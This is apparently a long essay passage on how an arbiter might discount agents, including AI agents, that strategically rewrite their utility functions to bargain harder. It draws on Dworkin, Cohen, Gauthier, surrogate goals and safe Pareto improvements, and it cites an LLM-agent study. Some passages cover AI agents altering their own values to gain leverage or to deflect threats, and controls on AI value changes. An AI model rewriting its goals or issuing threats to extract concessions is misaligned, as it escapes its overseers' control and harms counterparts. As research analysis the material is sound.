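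Chang also thinks that Dworkin excludes too much. Some people recycle out of moral conviction, and a planner who ignored the satisfaction they take in it would have a reason to make them recycle less. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell describe an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. If her enjoyment doesn't count, the performance may look like a waste. Chang proposes counting people's convictions about how they want to live themselves, but not their convictions about how others should live.

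The philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that laundering preferences was necessary, because he thought the pleasure of persecutors would never outweigh the suffering of their victims in a real case. Chang answers that, however strong the feelings on each side, enough persecutors would make their total pleasure greater than the victims' suffering. He concludes that the persecutors' preferences should get no weight, because a small weight would only raise the number of persecutors required.

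Partially discounting a rewritten utility function doesn't help if the agent can choose how large its numbers are. Suppose an arbiter gives A's rewritten utility function one tenth of the weight and A's original one the rest. A can then set its disutility for a low share at 2,400 instead of 240 and get exactly the award it would have had with full weight.

Dworkin's filter wouldn't remove the preference A gave itself, because wanting at least $80 concerns A's own share and is therefore a personal preference. If A had instead made itself hate any agreement that gives B more than $20, the preference would be external and the filter would remove it. Both preferences rule out the same splits of the $100, so an agent that knew about the filter would choose the personal one.

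### Content and origin

Harsanyi and Dworkin exclude a preference mainly because of its content (what it is a preference for), while discounting excludes it because of its origin (how and why the agent came to have it). Goodin's grounds are more varied, but most concern how a preference fits with the person's other preferences or with the purpose of the decision. The table compares a content filter like Harsanyi's with an origin filter that disregards preferences adopted through strategic rewriting.

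| Preference | Content filter | Origin filter |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelong wish to see others suffer | Leaves it out | Counts it |
| A wish for revenge, adopted to deter attackers | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| A distaste for shares below $80, adopted to get more | Counts it | Leaves it out |
| The same distaste, learned from experience | Counts it | Counts it |
| An aversion to breaking promises, adopted to win trust | Counts it | Leaves it out |

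Under an origin filter, two agents with identical utility functions can get different awards. The one that learned its distaste for low shares from experience gets $80, and the one that wrote that distaste into its utility function for the negotiation gets $50. Any content filter would treat the two agents the same, so an arbiter can't defend the discount by objecting to the preference itself.

Discounting doesn't require the arbiter to judge whether anyone's wants are decent, so it avoids much of the dispute over Dworkin's proposal, which is about who gets to make that judgement. An arbiter could also filter preferences by both content and origin, refusing to serve the sadist because of what he wants and the strategic rewriter because of how it came to want it.

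### The person who cultivates expensive tastes

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) discusses two objections to making everyone equally well off, both of which he traces to John Rawls. The first concerns offensive tastes, such as taking pleasure in discriminating against people. Cohen thinks an egalitarian can answer it by equalizing only inoffensive welfare, which leaves out offensive tastes because of their content. The second concerns expensive tastes. If one person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, equal welfare requires giving the second person more money. Nothing is wrong with liking wine, so if the wine lover has a weaker claim to the money, the reason must be something other than the content of his taste, perhaps how he acquired it.

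Dworkin's version of the case is the closest precedent for discounting. He imagined a man, Louis, who lives in a society that has made everyone equally well off. Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for rare foods and old claret, and is then worse off than everyone else unless he gets more money. Dworkin denied that the others owe him this money, because Louis is free to live whatever life he thinks best, but only with a fair share of resources.

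Cohen agrees about people like Louis but objects to how Dworkin's theory separates people's preferences from their resources and compensates only for a shortage of resources. He thinks this penalizes people who have expensive tastes through no fault of their own. Cohen would separate choice from luck instead. A customer who shops at the expensive store Fortnum & Mason because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market has no claim on others, who would be exploited if they had to pay for his easily avoidable waste. Someone who needs extra money for kidney dialysis does have a claim, because he did nothing to bring the need about. Cohen admits that many cases fall in between. A habitually grumpy person, for example, may or may not be to blame for being hard to cheer up.

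Discounting is closer to Cohen's view than to Dworkin's, because an arbiter that discounts still counts an expensive preference that an agent acquired by accident, and ignores it only if the agent chose it for strategic reasons. Thomas Scanlon's doubt about Cohen's view therefore applies to discounting too. According to Cohen, Scanlon thought that the choice itself matters only superficially, and that chosen expensive tastes have no claim on others because they are peripheral or idiosyncratic, and the person might easily not have had them. If Scanlon is right, an unusual distaste for shares below $80 may deserve little weight even when an agent acquired it innocently, and an arbiter should consider a preference's importance rather than its history. Cohen kept his emphasis on choice but amended his proposal to accommodate part of Scanlon's point.

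Louis and the strategic rewriter have different aims. Suppose ten people have $100 each, and each dollar buys one unit of welfare. Louis then acquires a taste that doubles what a unit costs him. To make everyone's welfare equal again, society must leave Louis with about $182 and everyone else with about $91, which gives each person about 91 units. Louis now has far more money but slightly less welfare than before, so he would cultivate the taste only if he valued it for some other reason, such as thinking it part of a better life. An agent that originally wanted dollars for their own sake would see the same change as a gain of $82, paid for by the other nine. The strategic rewriter adopts the new preference to get that money, so the case against paying it is stronger than the case against paying Louis.

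Dworkin contrasted Louis with Jude, whose tastes were so cheap that he needed less money than anyone else to be equally well off. Jude then took up bullfighting and needed more money, though still less than the others had. Dworkin saw no good reason to refuse him the extra money, even though Jude had cultivated his taste as deliberately as Louis had cultivated his.

Jude's case is awkward for discounting. The risk-averse B described at the start could raise its award from $33.33 to $50 by rewriting itself to value money linearly. An arbiter that discounts this strategic rewriting will hold B to $33.33. But B, like Jude, has asked for no more than an equal share. Anyone who thinks $33.33 was unfair to begin with will find it hard to see why B should be stuck with it. Discounting preserves whatever the bargaining solution would have awarded before the rewrite, even if that award was unfair.

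### The objection that the new preference is real

The main moral objection to discounting can be set out in four steps:

1. The rewritten utility function describes what A really wants. It is not a false report or a mistake about the facts.
2. If a decision frustrates what an agent really wants, this may be a cost to the agent and a reason against the decision.
3. The agent that bears this cost is the present A. An earlier version, with a different utility function, chose the change.
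4. So an arbiter that ignores the change may harm an agent that isn't answerable for it.

Harsanyi's account of utility supports the first two steps. He measured how well off a person is by his present informed preferences and made no use of past ones. He excluded what he called spurious preferences, which come from compulsion or self-deception, but A's distaste for low shares needn't involve either. He also accepted that people can acquire real preferences on purpose. A lonely man may look for friends purely out of self-interest, realize that he will gain more by caring about them, and try to do so. Harsanyi considered the resulting concern real. If the man changes partly because his friends will respond to real warmth, he has rewritten himself strategically, yet few people would want an arbiter to treat him as if he were still selfish.

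How much the second step matters depends on what kind of agent A is. Cohen distinguishes two meanings of welfare, enjoyment and the satisfaction of preferences. A preference can be satisfied or frustrated without its owner knowing. If A is a program that feels nothing, frustrating its preferences does it no harm if only enjoyment and suffering matter, but the loss may still count if satisfying preferences matters in itself.

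One reply is that a known rule of discounting will prevent most of the harm by discouraging rewriting, so that few agents end up with preferences that the arbiter frustrates. Harsanyi supported rule utilitarianism, which judges a moral code by the results of people generally following it. A rule utilitarian can accept that the present A is worse off under the rule and still defend the rule. The reply is weaker for an agent that rewrote itself before the rule existed or had no way of knowing about it. Discounting that agent's rewrite can still discourage others, but the agent had no chance to avoid the harm.

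Another reply is that the arbiter doesn't have to blame the present A for anything. Suppose a man inherits a painting that his father obtained by fraud. The son is innocent, but he still has to give it back. Similarly, the present A may be innocent of the rewrite and still have no claim to the extra $30 that the rewrite was meant to extract. If A says that the earlier version was a different agent, it has to explain why it should inherit that agent's bargaining position. People also generally still owe the debts they ran up before their wants changed.

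In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) gives a reason not to treat disappointment as a claim on others. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and enjoy their lives equally. Jack dreams of solving the riddle of the universe and thinks his life falls far short of what it could be. Jill has no comparable dream. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer resources from Jill to Jack. People can reasonably regret not having a fair share, but not lacking an unfairly large one, so we have to decide what is fair before we measure their regret. By this reasoning, A's disappointment with $50 gives it no claim on B unless A was entitled to more on other grounds. The argument requires a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on A's new wants. The award computed from the original utility functions could be that standard, but only for someone who already thinks it fair.

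Neither reply works well when the new preference is more like a need. If parents deliberately had a child with a costly illness because the state pays generous benefits for such children, the state would have good reason to deny the parents a profit, but not to leave the child untreated. Under Shlomi's extension of the rule to successors, an arbiter would ignore the successor's needs and consider only what its creator wanted, which seems too harsh if the successor can suffer. The arbiter could charge the creator for those needs, but that wouldn't work if the creator had handed over everything it owned.

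B has done nothing to make agreement harder, but loses $30 if the arbiter counts A's rewritten utility function. If the arbiter ignores that function, A's new preference goes unsatisfied. One of them has to lose out, and it seems fairer for that to be A, since A made the change. The case for this is stronger when B is a person who couldn't have rewritten their own preferences in response.

The arbiter may be able to reduce A's loss without taking anything from B. Leaving preferences out of a decision can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Suppose A has rewritten its utility function so that any share below $80 carries a disutility of 240, even one that a binding arbiter imposes. The $50 award is then worth −190 to A. Both parties would prefer a coin toss between an 80/20 split in A's favor and giving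 B everything, because the toss is worth −80 to A and gives B $60 on average instead of $50.

Chang deals with such conflicts by letting people give up their rights. Fairness determines the outcome when people's preferences conflict, unless everyone prefers a different outcome. An arbiter could follow this approach by awarding $50 to each side on the basis of the original utility functions, then letting the parties trade. Trading wouldn't restore the reward for rewriting, because B values money linearly and won't accept less than $50 on average, so no trade can raise A's average above $50.

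Trading exposes A to hard bargaining by B. Because A would accept any lottery it values above −190, B could push its own average payment up to almost $87.50, leaving A with about $12.50. To protect the rewritten A as well as B, an arbiter would have to limit the terms of the trade.

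## Telling strategic changes from ordinary ones

An arbiter that discounts strategic rewriting must decide which changes to ignore. The definition of strategic rewriting covers A's demand for $80, but also an aversion to breaking promises, which benefits the other side too. The arbiter needs a test it can apply to a particular change, and it should know which changes other than hard bargaining the test will flag.

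### Three tests

Under the audience test, an arbiter discounts a change if the agent would not have made it knowing that nobody could ever find out. A's distaste for low shares fails this test. If A had acquired it in secret, B would have kept offering $50 and A would have refused. To apply the test, the arbiter has to predict what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, so it needs records or a good model of the agent's reasoning.

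In the benefit test, the arbiter looks at a change's effects rather than the reasons for it, and discounts the change if it serves the original utility function only through other agents' responses. The arbiter compares three outcomes, using the original utility function to value each one. The figures below come from the $100 game and the earlier examples of the attacker and of Alice, who is nice only if she expects a reward.

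| Change | No change | Change, but others act as before | Change, and others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing shares below $80 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| A taste for revenge | −30 | −35 | 0 |
| An aversion to breaking promises | 0 | 0 | 40 |

All three changes benefit the agent making them only if others respond, so the arbiter discounts them all. It would not discount a change that deletes an unused part of an agent's utility function to save memory, because the agent gains from this whether or not anyone responds. The arbiter can apply the benefit test without knowing the agent's motives, but it must know the original utility function and be able to predict how others would act with and without the change.

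Under the harm test, an arbiter discounts a change to an agent's utility function if the counterpart ends up worse off, by its own utility function, than it would have been without the change. The arbiter must know what the counterpart wants and what it would otherwise have got, but can ignore the agent's motives.

### Eight cases

The table applies each test literally, with "no change" as the comparison for the harm test.

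| Case | Audience test | Benefit test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites itself to demand $80 | Discount | Discount | Discount |
| A builder gave the agent this demand from the start | No change to test | No change to test | No change to test |
| An agent adopts a taste for revenge only to deter attack | Discount | Discount | Discount |
| An agent sincerely changes its mind and becomes a tougher bargainer | Count | Discount | Discount |
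| A developer trains an agent to bargain hard | Discount, if applied to the developer | Discount | Discount |
| An agent comes to value keeping promises, to win trust | Discount | Discount | Count |
| Two agents merge their goals | Discount | Discount | Count, unless outsiders lose |
| An agent adopts a surrogate goal | Discount | Discount | Count, if the goal is well chosen |

Motives matter because a sincere change of mind can have the same results as a strategic one. Suppose experience teaches A to hate shares below $80, and A would have come to hate them even in secret. By A's original utility function, the results are the same as if it had rewritten itself for the negotiation. It gets $80 if B responds and nothing if B still offers $50. The benefit test therefore can't distinguish an agent that learned its distaste from one that wrote it in. The harm test can't either, because B loses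 $30 by raising its offer to $80, whether A's change was sincere or strategic.

The audience test separates them, but it works only if somebody made a decision. A developer might reward an agent for getting larger shares in thousands of practice negotiations. Training would then favour stubbornness because the other side gives way to it, even if the developer never thought about how anyone would respond. If the developer did intend to produce a stubborn negotiator, the arbiter can apply the audience test to the developer, using Shlomi's principle that the creator's utility function is what counts. Otherwise, only tests of effects will detect the change.

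An agent built with the $80 demand has no earlier utility function to go back to. Readers of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argued over an extreme case, a rock that in effect demands $9 out of $10. One reader thought the rock would do better than an agent that reasons about its opponent. The reply was that an opponent who accepts the demand only some of the time can hold the rock to slightly less than $5 on average. Shlomi described this procedure for greedy offers. It works against any stubborn opponent, whatever its history, so it would also penalize an agent that didn't adopt its demand strategically.

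The merger fails the audience and benefit tests even though both agents want it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer each make 60 of their favourite item while guarding against the other. If both come to value the two items equally, they can stop guarding and make 100 of each. An agent that merged alone would spend half its effort on the other's goal and make only 30 of its own item, so each changes only because the other responds. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences", because the paperclip maximizer gives up weight on paperclips only in exchange for another agent taking some on. An arbiter that discounted the merger would treat the two agents as rivals again.

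A merger between agents can help outsiders, harm them or leave them unaffected. If three agents who value money linearly must all agree on how to divide $90, the Nash solution gives each of them $30. If two of them merge and the arbiter treats them as one party, the pair and the outsider each get $45, so the outsider gains $15. If the arbiter still counts the pair as two parties with the same utility function, the outsider still gets $30. But a merged pair might be strong enough to take the outsider's property, which would worsen the outsider's disagreement point and reduce its award.

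### What separates an $80 demand from a price

The harm test gives the right answer for promises, and often for mergers, but it also discounts a taste for revenge adopted only to deter attack. The attacker in the earlier example would have gained 10 by attacking, so it is worse off when its victim becomes willing to retaliate. Most people would say that this loss doesn't count because the attacker had no right to attack, but the arbiter has to get that judgement from outside the harm test.

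Miller and colleagues face the same problem with blackmail. They ask how an opponent that won't settle for less than $80, which seems close to a blackmailer, differs from one that reasonably wants $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. They conclude that an agent couldn't easily rewrite itself to resist all blackmail and still be willing, for example, to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance.

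Comparing losses doesn't show which changes are strategic. Suppose A and B are splitting $100. A has always given in to firm demands and settled for $20, and now rewrites itself to refuse anything below $50. B's share falls from $80 to $50, a loss of $30. B also loses $30 when an A that used to get $50 rewrites itself to demand $80. To discount one change and not the other, the arbiter must already think that $50 is A's proper share.

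The arbiter could instead use a harm test, which compares B's position with where B would be if B had never met A. A robber's victim is worse off by that standard and a customer buying a latte is not, so the test seems to classify both cases correctly. But without A there would be no $100 to divide. B gains $20 even from the 80/20 split, and the test would allow any demand that left B at least a cent. It protects what people already have, but it can't help divide something they can get only by agreeing.

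Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and decision theory, offered another approach in a work of fiction about people from an invented society called dath ilan. On this account, a threat is a harmful act that makes sense only if one expects the target to change its behaviour in response. A government that crucifies people for not paying tax is making a threat, because the crucifixions are pointless unless they frighten others into paying. Exiling murderers to keep other citizens safe isn't a threat, because it achieves this even if no murderer is deterred. Ideal agents would refuse to give in to threats, so nobody would gain by threatening them.

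The benefit test applies much the same idea to changes in utility functions, so readers' objections to Yudkowsky's account apply to it too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. A player who turns down 40 per cent gives up money to influence the proposer. Read literally, Yudkowsky's definition therefore counts insisting on half as a threat, along with announcing that one will ignore all threats. One reader concluded that the definition must depend on fairness, so that holding out for a fair share isn't a threat.

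The price of the latte fits the literal definition too. If the drink costs $1.50 to make, a barista who refuses an offer of $3 loses $1.50 in profit. Refusing makes sense only because customers who know the price is firm will pay $3.95. Refusing $1 would make sense anyway, because it is below cost. So a fixed price partly reflects the seller's cost and partly serves to get the seller a larger share of the gain from trade, and the same could be said of most asking prices.

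Readers also pointed out that the definition doesn't count some alarming demands as threats. If bandits would profit from killing a farmer and taking all his wheat, their offer to spare him for half of it isn't a threat under the definition, because they would kill him for the wheat itself. Another reader asked what it means for a program to harm someone on purpose, given that its code simply runs. An arbiter using the audience test faces the same question and can answer it only if the program's choice depends in some traceable way on its predictions of how others will respond.

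A firm view of fairness wouldn't settle who should give way. As a commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* observed, the threatener and the target face similar choices. The target wants a policy of refusing no matter what the threatener does, to remove the incentive to threaten, while the threatener wants a policy of threatening no matter what the target does, to remove the incentive to refuse. The structure of the decision doesn't show which of them is defending itself.

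An arbiter with a bargaining solution can use the award computed from the original utility functions as the missing standard. B counts as harmed if A's change leaves B with less than this award. In the $100 game, the A that used to settle for $20 would be entitled to $50 if it valued money linearly all along, so its new firmness takes nothing B is entitled to. The standard is only as fair as the bargaining solution behind it. It also needs a disagreement point that doesn't reward threats of harm, a property bargaining theorists call threat resistance.

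### Keeping an assurance and carrying out a threat

Promises and threats both commit an agent to something it won't want to do when the time comes. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that keeping a promise can be rational even where carrying out a threat is not. He considers an agent that wants its life to go as well as possible and can't convincingly fake an intention.

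His example of an assurance concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together than alone. But the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour realizes this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone.

Gauthier thinks the retiring farmer is reasoning badly. In his view, a way of making decisions is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the actions it recommends and the actions it makes possible. A farmer who would return the help can sincerely say so, and he then gets help with his harvest. Even after repaying the neighbour, he is better off than if he had given no assurance, which gives him a reason to keep his word.

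A threat doesn't supply the same reason because, unlike an assurance, it succeeds when the agent doesn't have to act on it. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and the one who lives further along it plans to stop contributing, since the other will have to maintain the lane anyway. The other threatens to let it fall apart. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than making no threat and maintaining the lane alone.

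In the $100 game, if A demands $80 and neither side yields, A gets nothing when it could have had $50. If Gauthier is right, a rational A with its original utility function couldn't sincerely make this demand, because it would know that it was going to back down. Rewriting the function lets A make the demand sincerely, because refusing $50 is the best choice under the new function.

The promise to Alice is different because, by its original utility function, the agent is 40 better off after keeping its promise than if it had never made one. A rational agent of Gauthier's kind would therefore keep the promise without rewriting its utility function. An arbiter that discounted the agent's new aversion to breaking its word could still expect it to pay Alice. If this is correct, discounting harms promises much less than it first seems to.

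Many philosophers reject the premise. Gregory Kavka imagined an eccentric who will pay you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and by morning the money is yours whether you drink it or not. Gauthier says drinking is rational, because only someone who would drink can form the intention. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, since it achieves nothing by then. An arbiter that agrees with Kavka must expect the original agent to cheat Alice, and in that case discounting does destroy a gain that the agent and Alice could have shared.

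Gauthier also found that he couldn't fully separate assurances from threats. In one of his examples, a farmer values harvesting alone at 5. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance of one worth nothing, which averages 6.4. The neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional assurance. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping his word would leave him with 0 instead of 5. He would break it in that case, so he can't sincerely give the assurance.

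To allow for such risks, Gauthier judges a commitment as part of a general policy. The farmer can rationally keep his word even when he has been unlucky, if a policy of giving and keeping such assurances still leaves him better off than having no policy. But the same reasoning makes many threats rational again. A firm may rationally retaliate against a price cut at a loss to itself if its policy of retaliating is profitable overall. Likewise, an A that always demands $80 could rationally walk away from an opponent who refuses, if enough others give in.

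Gauthier's revised account still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever gain. He adds that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, since the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance. This means that whether a threat is rational depends partly on the arbiter's own rule. If A expects the arbiter to discount its $80 demand every time, A has no reason to adopt a policy of making that demand.

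Gauthier's first, sharper contrast concerns what the threatener loses if the threat fails. Even this contrast doesn't single out extortion, because a defender can lose as much as an aggressor. An agent that retaliates after a failed attempt at deterrence loses 35 instead of 30, so the contrast groups a taste for revenge with the $80 demand.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal, by contrast, is plainly strategic, but it can spare the agent a disaster without leaving the other side worse off. The idea comes from researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

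The post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that fears death threats and so gives itself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. It hopes that anyone who wants its money will now threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still pay, ideally just as often as before. But if it refuses and the threatener follows through, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

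*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical version. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner tells his AI agent to treat a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to run the advertisements. Suppose that leaving the market costs the owner $300 and brings the rival $300, that the advertisements would cost the owner $1,000, and that the agent gives in 80 per cent of the time. The rival gains $220 on average with either threat. The owner's average loss falls from $440 to $240 if the rival threatens to burn the money instead, because burning it doesn't harm the owner.

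If the rival ignored the surrogate goal and looked only at what the owner originally cared about, it would expect that threatening to burn money would achieve nothing, so it would threaten the advertising campaign instead. If everyone followed a blanket rule of discounting, it would bring back the harm that the surrogate goal was meant to prevent.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a threat to burn money at the same cost to the threatener, and checked whether an agent responded to both the same way. Two methods worked much better than just explaining the idea in a prompt. The first was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, a now dated model, to respond to the burning threats as it had responded to the ordinary ones. The second used three separate prompts, which had the model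 detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation.

The researchers kept these steps separate because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, since no real harm will follow, and so would in effect discount its own surrogate goal. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The scenarios measured how the agents responded, but a surrogate goal must also be credible, because a threatener who doubts it will go back to threatening real harm.

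Miller and colleagues describe a bolder version of the idea, in which a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet hostile agents visibly gives itself an enormous aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one increases its utility by its original utility function. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* similarly suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the original utility function, but calls this variant brittle. The paperclip maximizer's trick works only if its enemies target its current goals. An enemy that considered its original utility function would destroy paperclips instead of making them.

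### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a broader class of arrangements. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, the players would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. But the players might agree in advance to rule out some of the representatives' options and have them value outcomes differently from how the players do.

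*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that leaves all players better off with certainty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses a more general definition, which requires only that nobody end up worse off, whatever strategies the players would otherwise have used. Such a change is "safe" because the players don't have to predict how the negotiation would have gone or agree on what would be fair.

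Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil, and that will go to war if both insist on annexing it. Suppose that if only one insists, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If neither insists, each gains 2, and if they go to war, each loses 10. The countries agree to send unarmed delegates and to tell them to treat a deadlock as a loss of 10, though the real loss is 1. The delegates face the same payoffs the countries did, so they should behave in the same way. If the countries would have gone to war, each is now 9 better off, and otherwise nothing changes.

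Discounting the instruction would leave both countries worse off. If neither delegate can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each insists one time in six. Each country then averages about 1.67 when a deadlock means war and about 1.92 under the agreement. If the delegates worked from their countries' real values instead, a deadlock would seem a small loss, and each would insist two times in three. Each country would then average about 0.67, less than the 1.67 it averaged when a deadlock meant war.

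This calculation depends on the delegates playing two games the same way if the games look the same to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that proofs about safe Pareto improvements typically rely on such assumptions. They study safe Pareto improvements that use promises, such as a commitment not to use certain actions, that others can tell have been broken by watching the game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* uses a different method, renegotiation. The players' programs bargain as they would have anyway, and if they reach an outcome that both could improve on, they switch to a better one.

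Surrogate goals pass the harm test only if the other side loses nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast them with a commitment never to give in to threats, which hurts the threatener. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that a change that makes threats less profitable could lead the threatener to punish it by harming the original goals. A change that makes threats more profitable would attract more of them. The ideal surrogate goal makes no difference to the threatener, but this is hard to arrange. If the goal concerns platinum, for example, platinum may become cheaper or scarcer. According to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a main obstacle is that the parties will seldom know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

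An arrangement that makes conflict less harmful may tempt agents to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. In a research agenda, CLR expects counterparts to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if participating doesn't encourage higher demands. An arbiter applying the harm test should therefore check what the agent demanded as well as which goal it invited others to threaten. If the owner of the business had his agent concede only half the time because burned money can't hurt him, the rival's average gain would fall from $220 to $100.

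A developer that wants to keep its AI under control might forbid it to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency in which it couldn't reach anyone, so the same CLR agenda suggests an exception for that situation. An arbiter that discounted every strategic change would need a similar exception, because the freedom to adopt a surrogate goal doesn't help an agent if everyone else must ignore the goal.

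### Combining motive and entitlement

An arbiter can avoid most of these mistakes by discounting a change only if the agent would not have made it in secret and it would leave the counterpart with less than it was entitled to. A's rewritten $80 demand meets both conditions. The sincere change of mind doesn't meet the first. Promises, well-chosen surrogate goals, and mergers that don't harm outsiders don't meet the second. The arbiter wouldn't discount a taste for revenge that the agent acts on only against attackers, but it would if the agent also takes revenge on anyone who offers it less than $80.

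The combined rule needs more information than any of the three tests alone. It also doesn't cover an agent that changes under duress. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a powerful enemy of paperclips threatens war until a former paperclip maximizer agrees to hate paperclips. An arbiter using the combined rule would count this change because it benefits the enemy. An arbiter using only the audience test or only the benefit test would discount it, which seems better. For the combined rule to do the same, it would have to protect the agent's entitlements as well as its counterpart's.

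### An agent that has changed several times

Discounting also requires an arbiter to decide which earlier utility function to use. Suppose A starts out valuing money linearly, learns from experience to refuse shares below $60, and then rewrites itself twice before a negotiation. If each refusal is by a wide margin, the Nash solution gives these awards:

| Version of A | How the latest change came about | A's award |
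|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | $50 |
| Second, refuses less than $60 | Experience | $60 |
| Third, refuses less than $70 | Strategic rewriting | $70 |
| Fourth, refuses less than $80 | Strategic rewriting | $80 |

An arbiter that goes back only one version awards A $70, so A could profit by splitting a large rewrite into small ones. An arbiter that goes back to the first version awards A $50, but ignores something A learned. Using the last version before any strategic rewriting seems right here, and would give A $60.

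That rule fails if experience changes A after the rewrite. Suppose A starts out valuing money linearly, rewrites itself to demand $80, and later becomes risk-averse after a bad loss, so that without the rewrite its utility would now be the square root of its money. If the arbiter goes back to the version before the rewrite, A gets $50. But an agent with the same experience and no strategic rewrite would get only $33.33, so A has gained by rewriting itself even though the arbiter discounted the rewrite. An agent that expected to become a weaker bargainer could deliberately rewrite itself to preserve its old position. The arbiter can prevent this by removing only the strategic change and keeping the later one, which reduces the award to $33.33.

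An arbiter can't always remove one change from the middle of an agent's history. Suppose a paperclip maximizer comes to value thumbtacks through a merger, then learns from experience to prefer brass thumbtacks to steel ones. The later preference depends on the merger. To remove the merger, the arbiter would have to guess what the agent would have learned if it had kept caring only about paperclips.

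Miller and colleagues describe an agent that would be easier to handle because it accepts a change only if the change is an improvement by every utility function it has ever had. Each strategic change must then have served the first function, so an arbiter can work from that one to remove the reward for the whole series. But the agent's allies may have relied on a later function. If the thumbtack maximizer gave up half its own goal in exchange for the merger, it loses what it got in return when an arbiter restores its partner's original goal of making paperclips.

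Surrogate goals raise the same difficulty. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to drop it, or to protect it with another surrogate, since others can now use it to threaten the agent. If the agent deletes its aversion to the platinum sphere just as a threat arrives, the deletion is a strategic change that hurts the threatener. Going back to the agent's first utility function would not reverse the deletion, because that function lacked the aversion too. To keep the surrogate goal working, the arbiter would have to use the version that still had the aversion. The post's remedy is for the agent to commit to its new values, for instance by caring about keeping them. To make a surrogate goal credible, the post suggests building it into an AI system from the start, which would also leave the arbiter no earlier version to restore.

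## Bargaining rules that resist threats, and what they miss

An arbiter that protects each party's entitlements has to determine what they are, and most bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point, which threats can shift. Suppose that in the $100 game, A could damage B's property if the talks failed, at a cost of $40 to B and nothing to A. The disagreement point is then worth 0 to A and −40 to B. If A's share is x dollars, B's gain over a breakdown is 140 − x, so the Nash solution maximizes x × (140 − x) and awards A $70. If A could do $100 of damage, it would get all $100. A benefits without having to carry out the threat, because the award depends on what would have happened without an agreement.

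If B acquires an equally good weapon, the award returns to $50 each, and both have paid for weapons they never use. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) compared how efficient different bargaining solutions are when agents make costly, irreversible investments in "guns", which may improve their threats but leave less to share. Rewriting a utility function can also improve an agent's threats, and it may take far fewer resources than acquiring a weapon.

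### Variable threats and the CoCo value

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends it to situations where threats matter. Each party first chooses a threat, the strategy it will follow if they don't agree. The two threats set the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then determines the agreement. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement, so it may threaten something it would hate to do. The model assumes that the parties can commit to their threats, as strategic rewriting of their utility functions would allow.

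Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Their profits are as follows, with the first vendor's listed first:

| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
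|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and make $300 and $100. They would make $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport. If they can pay each other, they can split the extra $280 equally, which gives them $440 and $240. The second vendor goes to the airport, and the first pays the second $160.

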